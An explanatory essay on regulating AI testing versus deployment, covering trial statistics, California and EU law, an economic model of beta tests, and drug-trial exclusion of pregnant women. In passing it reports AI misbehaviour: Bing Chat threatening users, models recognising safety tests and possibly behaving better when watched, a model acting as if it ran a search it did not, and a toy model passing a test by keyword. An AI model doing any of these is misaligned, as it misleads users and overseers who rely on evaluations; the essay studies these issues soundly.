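# Restricting the Testing of AI Systems and Restricting Their Deployment

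## What testing rules and deployment rules restrict

A testing restriction forbids or limits trying out an AI system, whether in a laboratory, on a public road or through outside researchers who probe it for faults. A deployment restriction forbids or limits selling the system or putting it into ordinary use. Lawmakers use both, usually because they think the system might hurt someone, but the effects differ. A city that bars driverless taxi service until the makers have shown that the taxis are safe is restricting deployment. If it also bars test cars, no one can use its streets to find out how well the taxis work.

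Most rules for advanced AI take effect when a system is released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this approach to product law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it, that the danger comes from outside use, and that duties begin when the product enters the market. These assumptions fit toys well enough but often don't fit AI systems, because people can be testing a model and relying on it at the same time.

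### From the laboratory to general use

The earliest tests happen on the developer's own computers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "model testing" to mean running a fixed set of prompts through a system and judging the answers. In red-teaming, which comes next, people try to make the system misbehave. In a NIST pilot called ARIA 0.1, red-teamers tried to trick chatbots into revealing television plot twists, a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information.

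The company's own staff may then start using the model for real work. This is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal versions often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Some comply with any request, and some can launch training runs or change experimental code, which no customer's chatbot can do.

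Outside the company, a regulator may offer a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which it supervises a limited trial and relaxes some rules for the duration. (Some sandboxes offer only legal advice and involve no trial.) A field trial puts the system on real roads or in front of real patients or crowds, for a limited time and with records kept. The next stage is limited release, in which a small group gets the model before everyone else does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes beta testing and gated access as ways to do this. General use is the last stage, when the developer depends on post-market monitoring, which means collecting data on harms and failures in ordinary use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that a developer cannot revoke the release of a model with open weights, whose files anyone can download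 and run.

A developer can skip stages or run several at once, but keeping them separate is useful because they reveal different faults. NIST's pilot scored each application for risk from 0 to 10 at three levels of testing. An application meant to avoid television spoilers scored 2.29 with fixed prompts, 3.55 under red-teaming and 4.29 when testers used it realistically. A meal planner's score fell across the same levels, from 6.30 to 3.39 to 2.80. Two applications don't establish a general rule, but a regulator with only the laboratory scores would have underestimated the first one's risk and overestimated the second's. Even the realistic sessions fell well short of a field trial, since the testers were carrying out set tasks. According to NIST's description of the programme, a large number of such sessions can also show how often harm occurs and to whom. Some faults may not appear until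 real use, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of systems that rely on outdated information.

### Where a test turns into a release

A public beta of a chatbot is both a test and a release. The company opens an unfinished product to anyone who wants it and asks for bug reports. This is a test because the company is collecting failures in order to fix them, and a release because perhaps a million people are now acting on the chatbot's answers. The legal definition determines which rules the company must follow.

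Lawmakers have drawn the line between testing and deployment in different places. California's SB 53 regulates the most advanced AI models, and most of its duties apply from 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law distinguishes deployment from testing by purpose. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to an outside evaluator for testing therefore doesn't count as deployment.

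The California DMV uses permits to distinguish testing from deployment. Its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as any operation on public roads "outside of a testing program authorized by the department". The older wording depended on whether members of the public were operating the car or somebody was charging a fee. Now the same car on the same street can count as testing or deployment, depending on its manufacturer's permits. Payment still matters in the DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, which allows members of the public to ride in a test car only if they pay no fare and the manufacturer receives no compensation.

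American drug law, by contrast, treats every use of a drug as a test until the drug reaches the market. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an experiment as any use of a drug except the use of a marketed drug in medical practice. This leaves little room for a company to drift from testing into marketing.

The EU AI Act relies on two events, both defined in the European Commission's *Article 3*. "Placing on the market" means first making a system or general-purpose model available in the Union. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, including the supplier's own use. A field trial that meets the Act's conditions is neither of these, but it is still subject to the Act. In AGORA's copy of the text, the exemption for testing before market entry does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

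Internal use is the hardest case because there may be no clear moment of deployment. Engineers may try a coding model one week and depend on it a few months later without anyone having decided to deploy it. Kwon and Casper argue that rules built around a check before deployment fail here. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither statute defines the word. Stix and colleagues are more hopeful. They examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. That reading is possible, but a company's lawyers would presumably prefer a narrower one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats testing and deployment as one stage in the life of an AI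 agent.

### Four combinations

If one ignores the grey areas for a moment, a government has four options.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Both allowed | A publicly released AI model that its developer lets outside researchers probe |
| Only testing allowed | A self-driving car whose maker has a California testing permit but no deployment permit |
| Only deployment allowed | An approved drug that doctors prescribe in pregnancy although its trials excluded pregnant women |
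| Both banned | Heavy driverless trucks in California until April 2026 |

Allowing a product to be deployed but not tested seems perverse, and few legislators would choose it on purpose. It tends to happen by accident, when one group writes the rules that protect test subjects and another writes the rules for selling the product. Each set of rules can be sensible on its own, but together they allow people to use the product while preventing anyone from checking it properly.

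A total ban on testing and deployment is at least consistent, and governments can reverse it. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) reports that California opened its roads to both testing and deployment of driverless vehicles over 10,001 pounds at the same time. The table simplifies real rules. Most set limits and conditions, and a strict enough condition on testing can amount to a ban.

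### Two meanings of "less safe"

When people say that a rule makes a technology less safe, they may mean that each use becomes more dangerous, or that more people get hurt overall. A simple formula connects the two:

total harm = per-use risk × number of uses

Per-use risk is the chance of harm each time someone uses the system. The EU AI Act defines risk similarly, as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and NIST's definition is much the same. Neither definition includes the number of uses, so a system that is low-risk by either one can still injure more people than a dangerous system that hardly anyone uses.

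Deployment bans and testing bans affect different parts of the formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system harms someone once in every 10,000 uses and that people would use it 10 million times a year, causing 1,000 harms. A deployment ban prevents nearly all of those harms by cutting the number of uses to almost nothing, though the system itself remains just as dangerous. A ban on testing alone prevents none of them, and it keeps the developer and the regulator from learning the rate of harm, which might be much higher than they think.

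If the rules instead allow a trial of 50,000 uses, the trial will harm five people on average. If the developer learns enough from it to halve the risk, there will be 500 harms the following year instead of 1,000, so the trial will prevent far more harms than it causes.

The general condition is short. Let *p* be the original per-use risk, *n* the number of trial uses, *N* the number of later uses and *r* the fraction by which the trial's lessons cut the risk. Expected harm is *pN* without the trial and *pn* + (1 − *r*)*pN* with it. The trial reduces total harm whenever

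*r* > *n*/*N*

In the example *n*/*N* is 0.5%, so even a tiny improvement would outweigh the trial's risk. The original risk *p* cancels out, so on this arithmetic the threshold is the same for a dangerous system and a fairly safe one. The threshold is low because the trial is small compared with the use that follows. A public beta with millions of users has much less of this advantage.

This is a strong argument for testing, but it depends on some assumptions. One is that the product will go on sale with or without the trial. If it would otherwise never be released, the untested system harms nobody, and a trial only adds harm unless the product eventually does some good. Another is that a small trial will find the fault. Even a trial with no accidents in *n* independent uses shows only that the true accident rate is probably below about 3/*n*. The arithmetic also requires harms to be separate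 and roughly equal in size, so that a trial with 0.5% of the uses does about 0.5% of the damage. That seems reasonable for chatbots that give bad recipes, but much less so for a system that could do something catastrophic the first time it runs.

The number of uses may not stay fixed either, because good trial results bring approval and customers. If a trial halves the risk and the number of uses then triples, yearly harm in the example rises from 1,000 to 1,500, even though each user is safer. Whether this is bad depends on what the system replaces, which the formula leaves out. A city that bans driverless cars, for example, still has crashes caused by human drivers.

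### When one ban does the work of both

All this assumes that a government can restrict testing and leave deployment alone, or the reverse. Often it can't.

Where approval depends on trial data, a testing ban also blocks deployment. Before applying for a deployment permit in California, the maker of an ordinary self-driving car must have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the department must also be satisfied that the manufacturer has done enough testing. A manufacturer without a testing permit therefore cannot get a deployment permit. Total harm from the cars then stays near zero, so the testing ban looks successful, but nobody learns the per-use risk or gathers evidence that could justify lifting the ban. However, California lets makers of driverless trucks do much of their required mileage in other jurisdictions,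 so a local testing ban may move some tests there instead of preventing them.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model, but it sets no minimum amount of testing. Under a law like that, an obstacle to testing wouldn't hold back a model's release, and people would end up using a model that was less well understood.

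A deployment ban can also block a test that needs real users. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step, partly to learn about uses it didn't expect. If the law counts access by the first small group of outside users as deployment, the developer can't gather that evidence under a ban. A written exception solves this problem, and the EU's rule on real-world testing and SB 53's rule on evaluation are both examples.

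A deployment ban may also leave a developer's internal use of AI unrestricted. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act's ban on non-compliant deployment would not apply to a system that never leaves the company, however capable it is and however much work it does.

### The case against each ban

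The main complaint about testing bans is that they prevent people from gathering the evidence needed for safe use. A regulator who forbids tests for five years will know little more at the end than at the start. If the product reaches the market anyway, its customers become the test subjects, without the records or time limit of a trial.

The main complaint about tests is that they can harm people who never agreed to them. David Janků, in CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, cites a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car on a test drive killed a pedestrian after engineers had disabled an emergency brake. Consent rules don't cover such cases well. The EU AI Act defines informed consent for the "subject" of a real-world test, meaning a person who participates in it, and a pedestrian crossing the road is not a participant.

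METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* extends the concern to internal tests. METR, which evaluates advanced models, observes that checks before sale make sense when the main risk falls on the buyer, as with cars and toys. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released, because thieves may copy it, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals while the company is still training it. The formula above also doesn't cover theft, because possessing the model creates the danger even if the company never runs it again.

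METR wants companies to test models earlier, before staff use them widely, and to improve security and disclosure. It doesn't call for less testing. Janků wants governments to go further and name some systems as too risky to develop, so those systems would never be built or tested.

Both complaints can be true of the same test, and how much each matters depends heavily on what the test involves. Running a list of questions on an isolated computer endangers almost nobody, so a ban on it needs a justification other than the risk of an accident. Testing a two-tonne car or an AI agent with internet access is more dangerous, so it makes sense to ask who is nearby, how quickly someone can stop the test, and whether anyone will act on the results.

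## How much a trial can reveal before full release

What a regulator can learn from a trial depends first on how many people take part. A trial can finish without an accident because it was too small to include one.

### What zero harm proves

Suppose 3,000 people each use a product once and none of them is harmed. The true rate of harm might be zero, but it might also be 1 in 5,000, since at that rate a trial of this size would still end without any harm more often than not. Statisticians use the rule of three to work out how high the rate could plausibly be.

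Let *p* be each person's chance of harm and *n* the number of people. If the cases are independent, one person escapes harm with probability 1 − *p*, and everyone escapes with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% limit, find the value of *p* at which such a lucky result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

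*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a trial of 3,000 people harms nobody, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is still about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million later uses would harm about 1,000 people.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to their fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their endoscopic operations. Drug regulators use it too. According to the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the maker of a long-term drug for a condition that isn't life-threatening should generally give it to 1,500 people before approval. If none of them has a particular side effect, its rate is probably below 1 in 500. But only 100 of them need to take the drug for a full year, so a side effect that takes a year to appear could affect up to 3% of patients and still not turn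 up in the trial.

The limit is also weaker for any subgroup in the trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the formula separately by age and sex. If 300 of the 3,000 people are over 75, the limit for them is only 1 in 100. A count of zero is also weak evidence of safety if nobody looked hard for harm, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search was and how long it lasted.

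AI developers often report results of zero to which the formula doesn't apply. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, which aren't independent trials of everything the model might do. Some developers report a rate of 0% without the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether it means none in ten, none in ten thousand, or a small rate rounded down.

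*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any limit on the number of trials, some harms are too rare for a clean result to be useful evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. Testers can sometimes get around this problem by counting borderline answers as failures, because they are more common than disastrous ones.

Treating 3/*n* as a forecast would be a mistake. Someone who entered 1 in 1,000 into a cost-benefit calculation would be assuming nearly the worst rate consistent with the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire, and recommends combining the trial with whatever else is known about the product. A regulator who relied on 3/*n* alone to choose between two products with clean records would always prefer the one with the bigger trial.

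### When a trial is worth the harm it causes

Suppose a hypothetical health chatbot gives harmful advice about mixing medicines in 1 of every 500 uses. A trial of 3,000 uses would harm six people on average and would be almost certain (99.8%) to harm at least one, so the developer would probably find the fault. If the developer then halved the risk, the chatbot would harm about 1,000 people over the next million uses instead of 2,000, so the trial would have prevented about 1,000 harms while causing about six.

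The earlier condition for a worthwhile trial, *r* > *n*/*N*, took it for granted that the developer would learn something. If the developer can fix the fault only after seeing at least one case of harm, the trial is worthwhile when

[1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] × *rpN* > *pn*

The bracket on the left is the chance of seeing a case, *rpN* is the number of later harms that the fix would prevent, and *pn* is the expected harm in the trial. Changing one number at a time gives these averages:

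| Change to the example | Harms in the trial | Later harms prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 998 |
| The fix removes only 0.2% of the risk | 6 | 4 |
| Only 4,000 later uses | 6 | 4 |
| The risk is 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The risk is 1 in 1 million | 0.003 | 0.0015 |

The trial isn't worth its harm in the second, third and fifth rows. A useless fix and a tiny market are fairly obvious reasons. The last row is less obvious, because the trial itself is very safe. The trouble is that it's also very unlikely to find anything. When a fault is this rare, the chance of seeing it is roughly *pn*, which cancels with the *pn* on the other side and leaves

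*rpN* > 1

For rare faults, a trial of almost any size is worth running if the fix would prevent more than one harm in all later use.

The size of a worthwhile trial still affects how much good it does, because past a certain point extra testing does more harm than the extra information can prevent. In the fourth row, where the risk is 1 in 100,000, the best trial has about 160,000 uses. It harms 1.6 people on average and prevents 4.0 later harms, for a net gain of 2.4. A trial of 300,000 uses is more likely to find the fault, but it harms an average of three people, so the net gain falls to about 1.8.

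Nobody knows *p* in advance, so no regulator could calculate the ideal size this precisely. The example also assumes that the developer learns nothing until someone gets hurt. If a pharmacist checks each answer before the patient acts on it, the developer can find the same fault with far less harm. A trial use might also do more damage than a later one, but in the original example it would have to do about 166 times as much before the trial stopped being worthwhile.

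### Who should choose the size of the trial

A developer may want a bigger trial than a regulator does, even if both see the same results. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain why, using an economic model with one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can sell the product to some of the public as a beta test. In the second, it either releases the product to everyone or withdraws it.

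The product may harm its users, who will pay less for it if they expect that harm. It may also harm everyone else, for example by making fraud easier, and the price doesn't reflect this. The developer suffers from this wider harm only as a member of the public. So without regulation, the developer will sometimes release a product that does more harm than good.

Economists usually propose making the developer pay for the damage. This works in the model if the developer and the rest of society agree about the risk, but Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is more optimistic and that neither side changes its mind merely because the other disagrees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product will earn $10 million, the regulator expects it to do $15 million of damage, and the developer expects $5 million. If the developer pays only for damage that occurs, it expects a $5 million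 profit and goes ahead. Limited liability makes this worse, since a company that can lose only its revenue has no reason to worry about damage beyond that.

The regulator could instead charge for the expected damage in advance. A bill for $15 million would stop the release, whatever the developer believed. In the model, advance taxes can lead to the right release decision in the second period if they are corrected for the developer's different beliefs, but they still lead to too much testing in the first. This is because a beta test gives the developer a chance to learn that the product is safe enough to sell to everyone, and an optimistic developer thinks good news is likely and so values the test too highly.

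The chance that a test of *m* people produces useful information is (*m*/*K*)^*a*, where *K* is the number of people needed to make this certain and *a* determines how quickly the chance rises with *m*. If *a* is one half, the size of test that the developer wants grows with the square of its benefit-cost ratio for information. A developer whose ratio is twice the regulator's would therefore want a test four times as large, unless that exceeded *K*. In principle, a regulator could adjust the first tax to remove this excess, but it would have to know what the developer believed, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be more pessimistic than it was.

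Guerreiro and colleagues recommend direct control instead. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a beta test, and sets the maximum number of testers. After seeing the results, it approves the product or orders its withdrawal. Because the regulator makes both decisions, the developer's private beliefs no longer matter. The policy resembles the regulatory sandbox that Britain's financial regulator set up in 2015. More than 50 financial regulators have since copied that sandbox.

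In this model, a complete testing ban is never the best policy for a risky product, because a small enough test is always worthwhile. That conclusion depends heavily on how quickly small tests produce information. If *a* is one half, a test with 1% of the people needed for certainty has a 10% chance of working. For the rare faults in the chatbot example, 1% of the uses gives only about 1% of the chance of detection, and sometimes no test is worth its harm. The model also treats beta testing and red-teaming the same, although hired experts probing an isolated system expose far fewer people to danger than a public beta.

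Other assumptions favour testing. The developer can withdraw the product completely after the first period, which isn't true of a model whose weights are on the internet. The results are public, and the short-term harm equals the long-term harm on average, so the test doesn't systematically overstate or understate the long-term harm. The regulator's beliefs also count as society's, but if the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will keep useful products off the market.

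### Producing evidence instead of waiting for it

Companies don't always publish bad results. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, threatened some of its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. They are replying to politicians and researchers who want strong evidence of harm before governments heavily restrict AI. They object that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies control so much of it and partly because some harms are hard to measure.

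Past success can also be misleading. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Nine flights are too few for the 3/*n* shortcut, but the full equation shows that they could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to delay them. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or report accidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they will help to produce it. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for these rules, including independent risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reports on how models behave after release. When they compared six countries and the EU in February 2025,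 only the EU required reports on models' behavior after release.

They consider the objection that this paperwork would burden developers, and answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of it. They also expect companies to keep worse records if the law doesn't require good ones. Lawyers commonly warn staff against putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's email about them can later help the other side in court.

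On this reasoning, a testing ban has a larger downside than most substantive rules because it also cuts off evidence. A deployment ban cuts off evidence from ordinary use but still allows laboratory tests and risk assessments. Casper and colleagues' distinction also suggests that the government could allow dangerous tests but regulate how developers run them, for example by requiring isolation from the internet.

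### Whether tests predict behaviour in use

A test is informative only if it resembles real use closely enough, and Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that tests of modern AI don't. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30, because the same physics governs both crashes. Drug researchers have theories about how body weight affects a dose. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a deep learning model turns a question into an answer, so good answers to one set of questions don't guarantee good answers to another.

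Stanovsky and colleagues use the example of a talking toy to show how a model can pass a safety test without being safe. A regulator tests whether the toy refuses dangerous requests, but every dangerous request in the test contains the word "help", and none of the safe ones does. A toy that refused any sentence containing "help" would get a perfect score, but it might still give a child bomb-making instructions if the request didn't include that word. A longer test wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because developers can keep adjusting a model until it passes.

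One proposal would require a human to approve every decision an AI system makes in high-risk work, however well the system scores on tests. Another would require warning labels on low-risk products. Neither requires a ban on testing. A failed test can reveal a real danger even if a pass proves little, and a ban would prevent people from discovering those failures.

I think the argument is strong against certifying a model with a fixed list of questions, but weaker against field trials. The rule of three requires the trial to be a fair sample of later use, but it doesn't require a theory of how the product works. If researchers pick 3,000 real conversations at random, they can estimate how often the model misbehaves without knowing why. The estimate goes wrong when people start using the model differently, which they often do.

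OpenAI has tested this idea on its own models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had a newer model write one instead. They counted the bad replies and compared the count with what happened after release. When the rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. A conventional test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Both percentages come from only 13 cases.

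For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each problem would be as common as it had been with the previous model. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model does a sum in its web browser and behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Very rare disasters are even harder to predict, because a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including one that happens once in 10 million.

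Another weakness of conventional tests is that models can often recognise them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than usual. To look for signs of this, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. But the report acknowledges that a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

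In medicine, too, good test scores can hide problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) breaks down the gap between test results and performance in use into several untested assumptions. One might be that patients describe their symptoms as clearly as an exam question does. Researchers can check these assumptions one at a time, in increasingly realistic stages, before release. A ban on field trials would block the later stages, which probably matter most.

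The OpenAI study also shows how a deployment ban can make testing worse. Its best predictions relied on recent conversations from a model that the public was already using. When the study used an older public collection of chats instead, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Those predictions are still useful, but a developer with a completely new kind of product might have no conversations to use.

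Realistic testing of agents is risky because they can edit files and send messages. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased agent working on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. They instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. With enough background information, the model produced responses that an AI judge could not reliably tell from real ones. If this works more widely, a government could ban some live tests without losing all the information they would have produced.

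Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, would put most of the effort into monitoring AI after release. Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the AI companies Databricks and Anyscale, argues that no regulator can foresee every task and tool, including tools that don't exist yet. Under this proposal, tests before release would remain as a basic check. Independent assessors would keep examining how systems behave after release, and the law would hold someone responsible for the harm those systems do.

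Monitoring's great advantage is the number of uses it covers. Three million independent uses without harm would bring the limit down to 1 in a million, far below what most trials could achieve. But monitoring detects harm only after people have been hurt. Stoica's comparison with human criminals also has a weakness. Stanovsky and colleagues note that punishment can't reform an AI system. It can deter the company behind the system, but Guerreiro and colleagues use a model to show why an overconfident company may not be deterred enough.

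A ban only on pre-release testing would do less damage under Stoica's approach than under one that relied on certification. A ban that also covered released systems would be much worse, because independent assessors could no longer probe them. A deployment ban would leave no ordinary use to monitor, so regulators would have to rely on the tests Stoica trusts least.

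## Drug trials and the exclusion of pregnant women

Medicine has the longest record of what happens when the rules for testing a product diverge from the rules for using it. American doctors may prescribe most approved drugs to pregnant women, although manufacturers have rarely tested those drugs in pregnancy. Researchers have had about half a century to study the consequences of this gap.

### Permission to test and permission to sell

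An American drug company needs the FDA's permission at two points. The first comes before it gives a new drug to people, when it files an investigational new drug application containing its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The FDA can block a trial, or stop one already under way, by imposing a clinical hold. It can do this if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. It can also impose a hold on a later-stage trial if the design is too poor to answer the trial's question.

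Trials then go through phases that measure different things. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to a few healthy people to look for basic toxicity. In Phase II, they give it to patients, 100 to 200 in the FDA's 1977 description, to see whether it works and to keep watching for side effects. In Phase III, they test it on a larger group that is more like the people who would eventually take it, including people with other illnesses. The company then sends all its results to the FDA and asks for permission to sell the drug.

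Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this combination of compulsory tests and a veto "approval regulation". Because the FDA can veto a drug, a company that wants to sell it has to test it the way the FDA wants. Companies also run more tests than they otherwise would, since the FDA usually wants stronger evidence than they do.

The FDA has much less leverage after approval, when Phase IV trials are supposed to look for long-term effects. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

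In 2026 the FDA has been trying to speed up testing. Its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) covers research from the investigational application to the last trials before approval. The agency has also proposed a pilot in which outside institutions would help companies write and review plans for the first tests in people, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*.

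### Thalidomide and the 1977 guideline

From 1956 to 1962, doctors in Europe prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness. The drug caused severe and often fatal limb defects, which the animal studies had missed. In *Clinical Trials in Pregnancy and the “Shadows of Thalidomide”*, Waggoner and Lyerly put the number of affected pregnancies at more than 10,000 worldwide. Few were in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug.

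At the time, though, the FDA had little control over testing. While Kelsey was holding up the application, the American company Merrell supplied thalidomide tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Merrell called this an investigation, but many of the doctors kept no proper records, so it was closer to an early release than a trial. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA authority over clinical trials and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

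Kelsey thought the disaster showed the need for more research. In later speeches she said that "a well-controlled clinical study involving comparatively few patients during early pregnancy" should have exposed the danger. Regulators instead restricted such research. By the 1970s doctors had also discovered that diethylstilbestrol, a drug given to prevent miscarriage, could cause a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who took it. Waggoner and Lyerly point out that both drugs did their damage because they had gone into ordinary use without enough careful research, not because women had taken part in it.

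The FDA's 1977 guideline nevertheless concentrated on keeping women out of trials. It excluded any woman capable of becoming pregnant from Phase I and early Phase II trials, even if she was single or using birth control. It made an exception for women in prison, on the theory that they wouldn't conceive there. Women who could become pregnant might join later trials if the early results were good and they avoided pregnancy. Pregnant women were not to receive experimental drugs unless they had a life-threatening disease. Meek notes in *“General Considerations for the Clinical Evaluation of Drugs” (1977)*, an encyclopedia article on the guideline, that it was only a recommendation. Drug companies adopted it widely anyway, and many investigators read it as a reason to leave women out of trials altogether.

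The guideline didn't restrict prescriptions. Approval for adults covers pregnant women unless the FDA specifies otherwise, so once a drug was on sale, doctors could prescribe it to pregnant women even if they had been excluded from every trial. The risk moved from trials to clinics, where often nobody kept records.

### The rules since 1993

In 1993 the FDA removed the restriction on women in early trials. Gerbier and Panchaud (2023), in *Specialty grand challenge editorial innovative approaches for pharmacoepidemiologic research in pregnancy*, describe the new guideline, which also asked companies to study differences in how men's and women's bodies process drugs. Since 2000 the FDA has been able to put a trial on hold for excluding people because they might have children, if the drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes. But that rule expressly leaves out women who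 are already pregnant, and trials usually drop participants who become pregnant.

*Points to Consider on the Use of Medicines in Pregnancy* (Alexe, Wurst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the rules in several countries and found no law that requires companies to test new drugs in pregnancy. By contrast, the FDA can order companies to study certain drugs in children, and the EU has required plans for such studies since 2007. The share of European drug programmes with trials in children has since risen by more than half, and the rules have led to 260 new medicines or new uses for children.

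In May 2025, international drug regulators endorsed draft guidance on including pregnant women in clinical trials, and the FDA published it for comment that July, according to Mondaq's *FDA Announces Availability of ICH Draft Guidance* (2025). FDA's *E21 Inclusion of Pregnant and Breastfeeding Women in Clinical Trials* advises companies to consider including pregnant women whenever women of childbearing age are likely to use the drug, to plan for this from the start of development, and to have a reason if they decide not to collect the data. This would reverse the old default of excluding pregnant women, but the guidance will not be binding. The final version isn't due until early 2028, according to *EMA Publishes Comments on ICH E21*.

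The US health department has also stopped listing pregnant women as an example of a "vulnerable" group in its ethics rules. Many people found the label insulting because it suggested that pregnant women couldn't make their own decisions. The FDA's rules still used it in 2025.

The change in official attitudes has had little effect on trials so far. Fewer than 1% of American drug trials enrol pregnant women, a share that hasn't changed in 15 years, according to Brown University's *Fewer than 1% of U.S. clinical drug trials enroll pregnant participants* (2025). Most of the trials that do enrol them concern pregnancy itself, for example preventing early labour. The researchers found only 19 for non-infectious chronic conditions such as asthma or depression.

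*Breaking the Cycle* (Hulme, Bielli and colleagues, 2025) blames the exclusion of pregnant women partly on incentives. Including them adds to a company's costs and risks terrible publicity, while leaving them out is normal practice. Funders, universities and regulators each wait for somebody else to go first. Liability probably matters too, because a child injured in a trial has an obvious claim against the company running it, whereas the harm from a missing trial is spread across thousands of patients who may never learn the cause.

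### What doctors still don't know

Researchers checked the evidence on 172 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2010, and the risk of birth defects was undetermined for about 98% of them. *Experiences and Perspectives of Marketing Authorisation Holders towards Medication Safety Monitoring* (Sillis, Foulon and colleagues, 2022) reports this figure, along with an estimate that a drug with an undetermined risk takes 27 years on average to get a more precise rating. That average must come from older drugs, since none of the 172 had been on sale for that long. Newer drugs may get a more precise rating sooner, but there is little sign of rapid improvement. Among 290 drugs approved from 2010 to 2019, fewer than 20% of new labels included human data on pregnancy and breastfeeding, according to *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety*.

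Most of the drugs whose risk is "undetermined" may well be harmless to a fetus, but a woman with epilepsy or severe depression has to decide whether to keep taking hers without knowing if it is safe. In a survey of more than 1,200 women, 79% had taken at least one medicine while pregnant, and 63% of those had changed their medication. Of the women who stopped a drug, skipped a dose or took less, more than a third did so without advice from a doctor or other professional. Stopping a drug can be more dangerous than continuing it. Kelsey gave the example of diabetes, which can cause birth defects if untreated.

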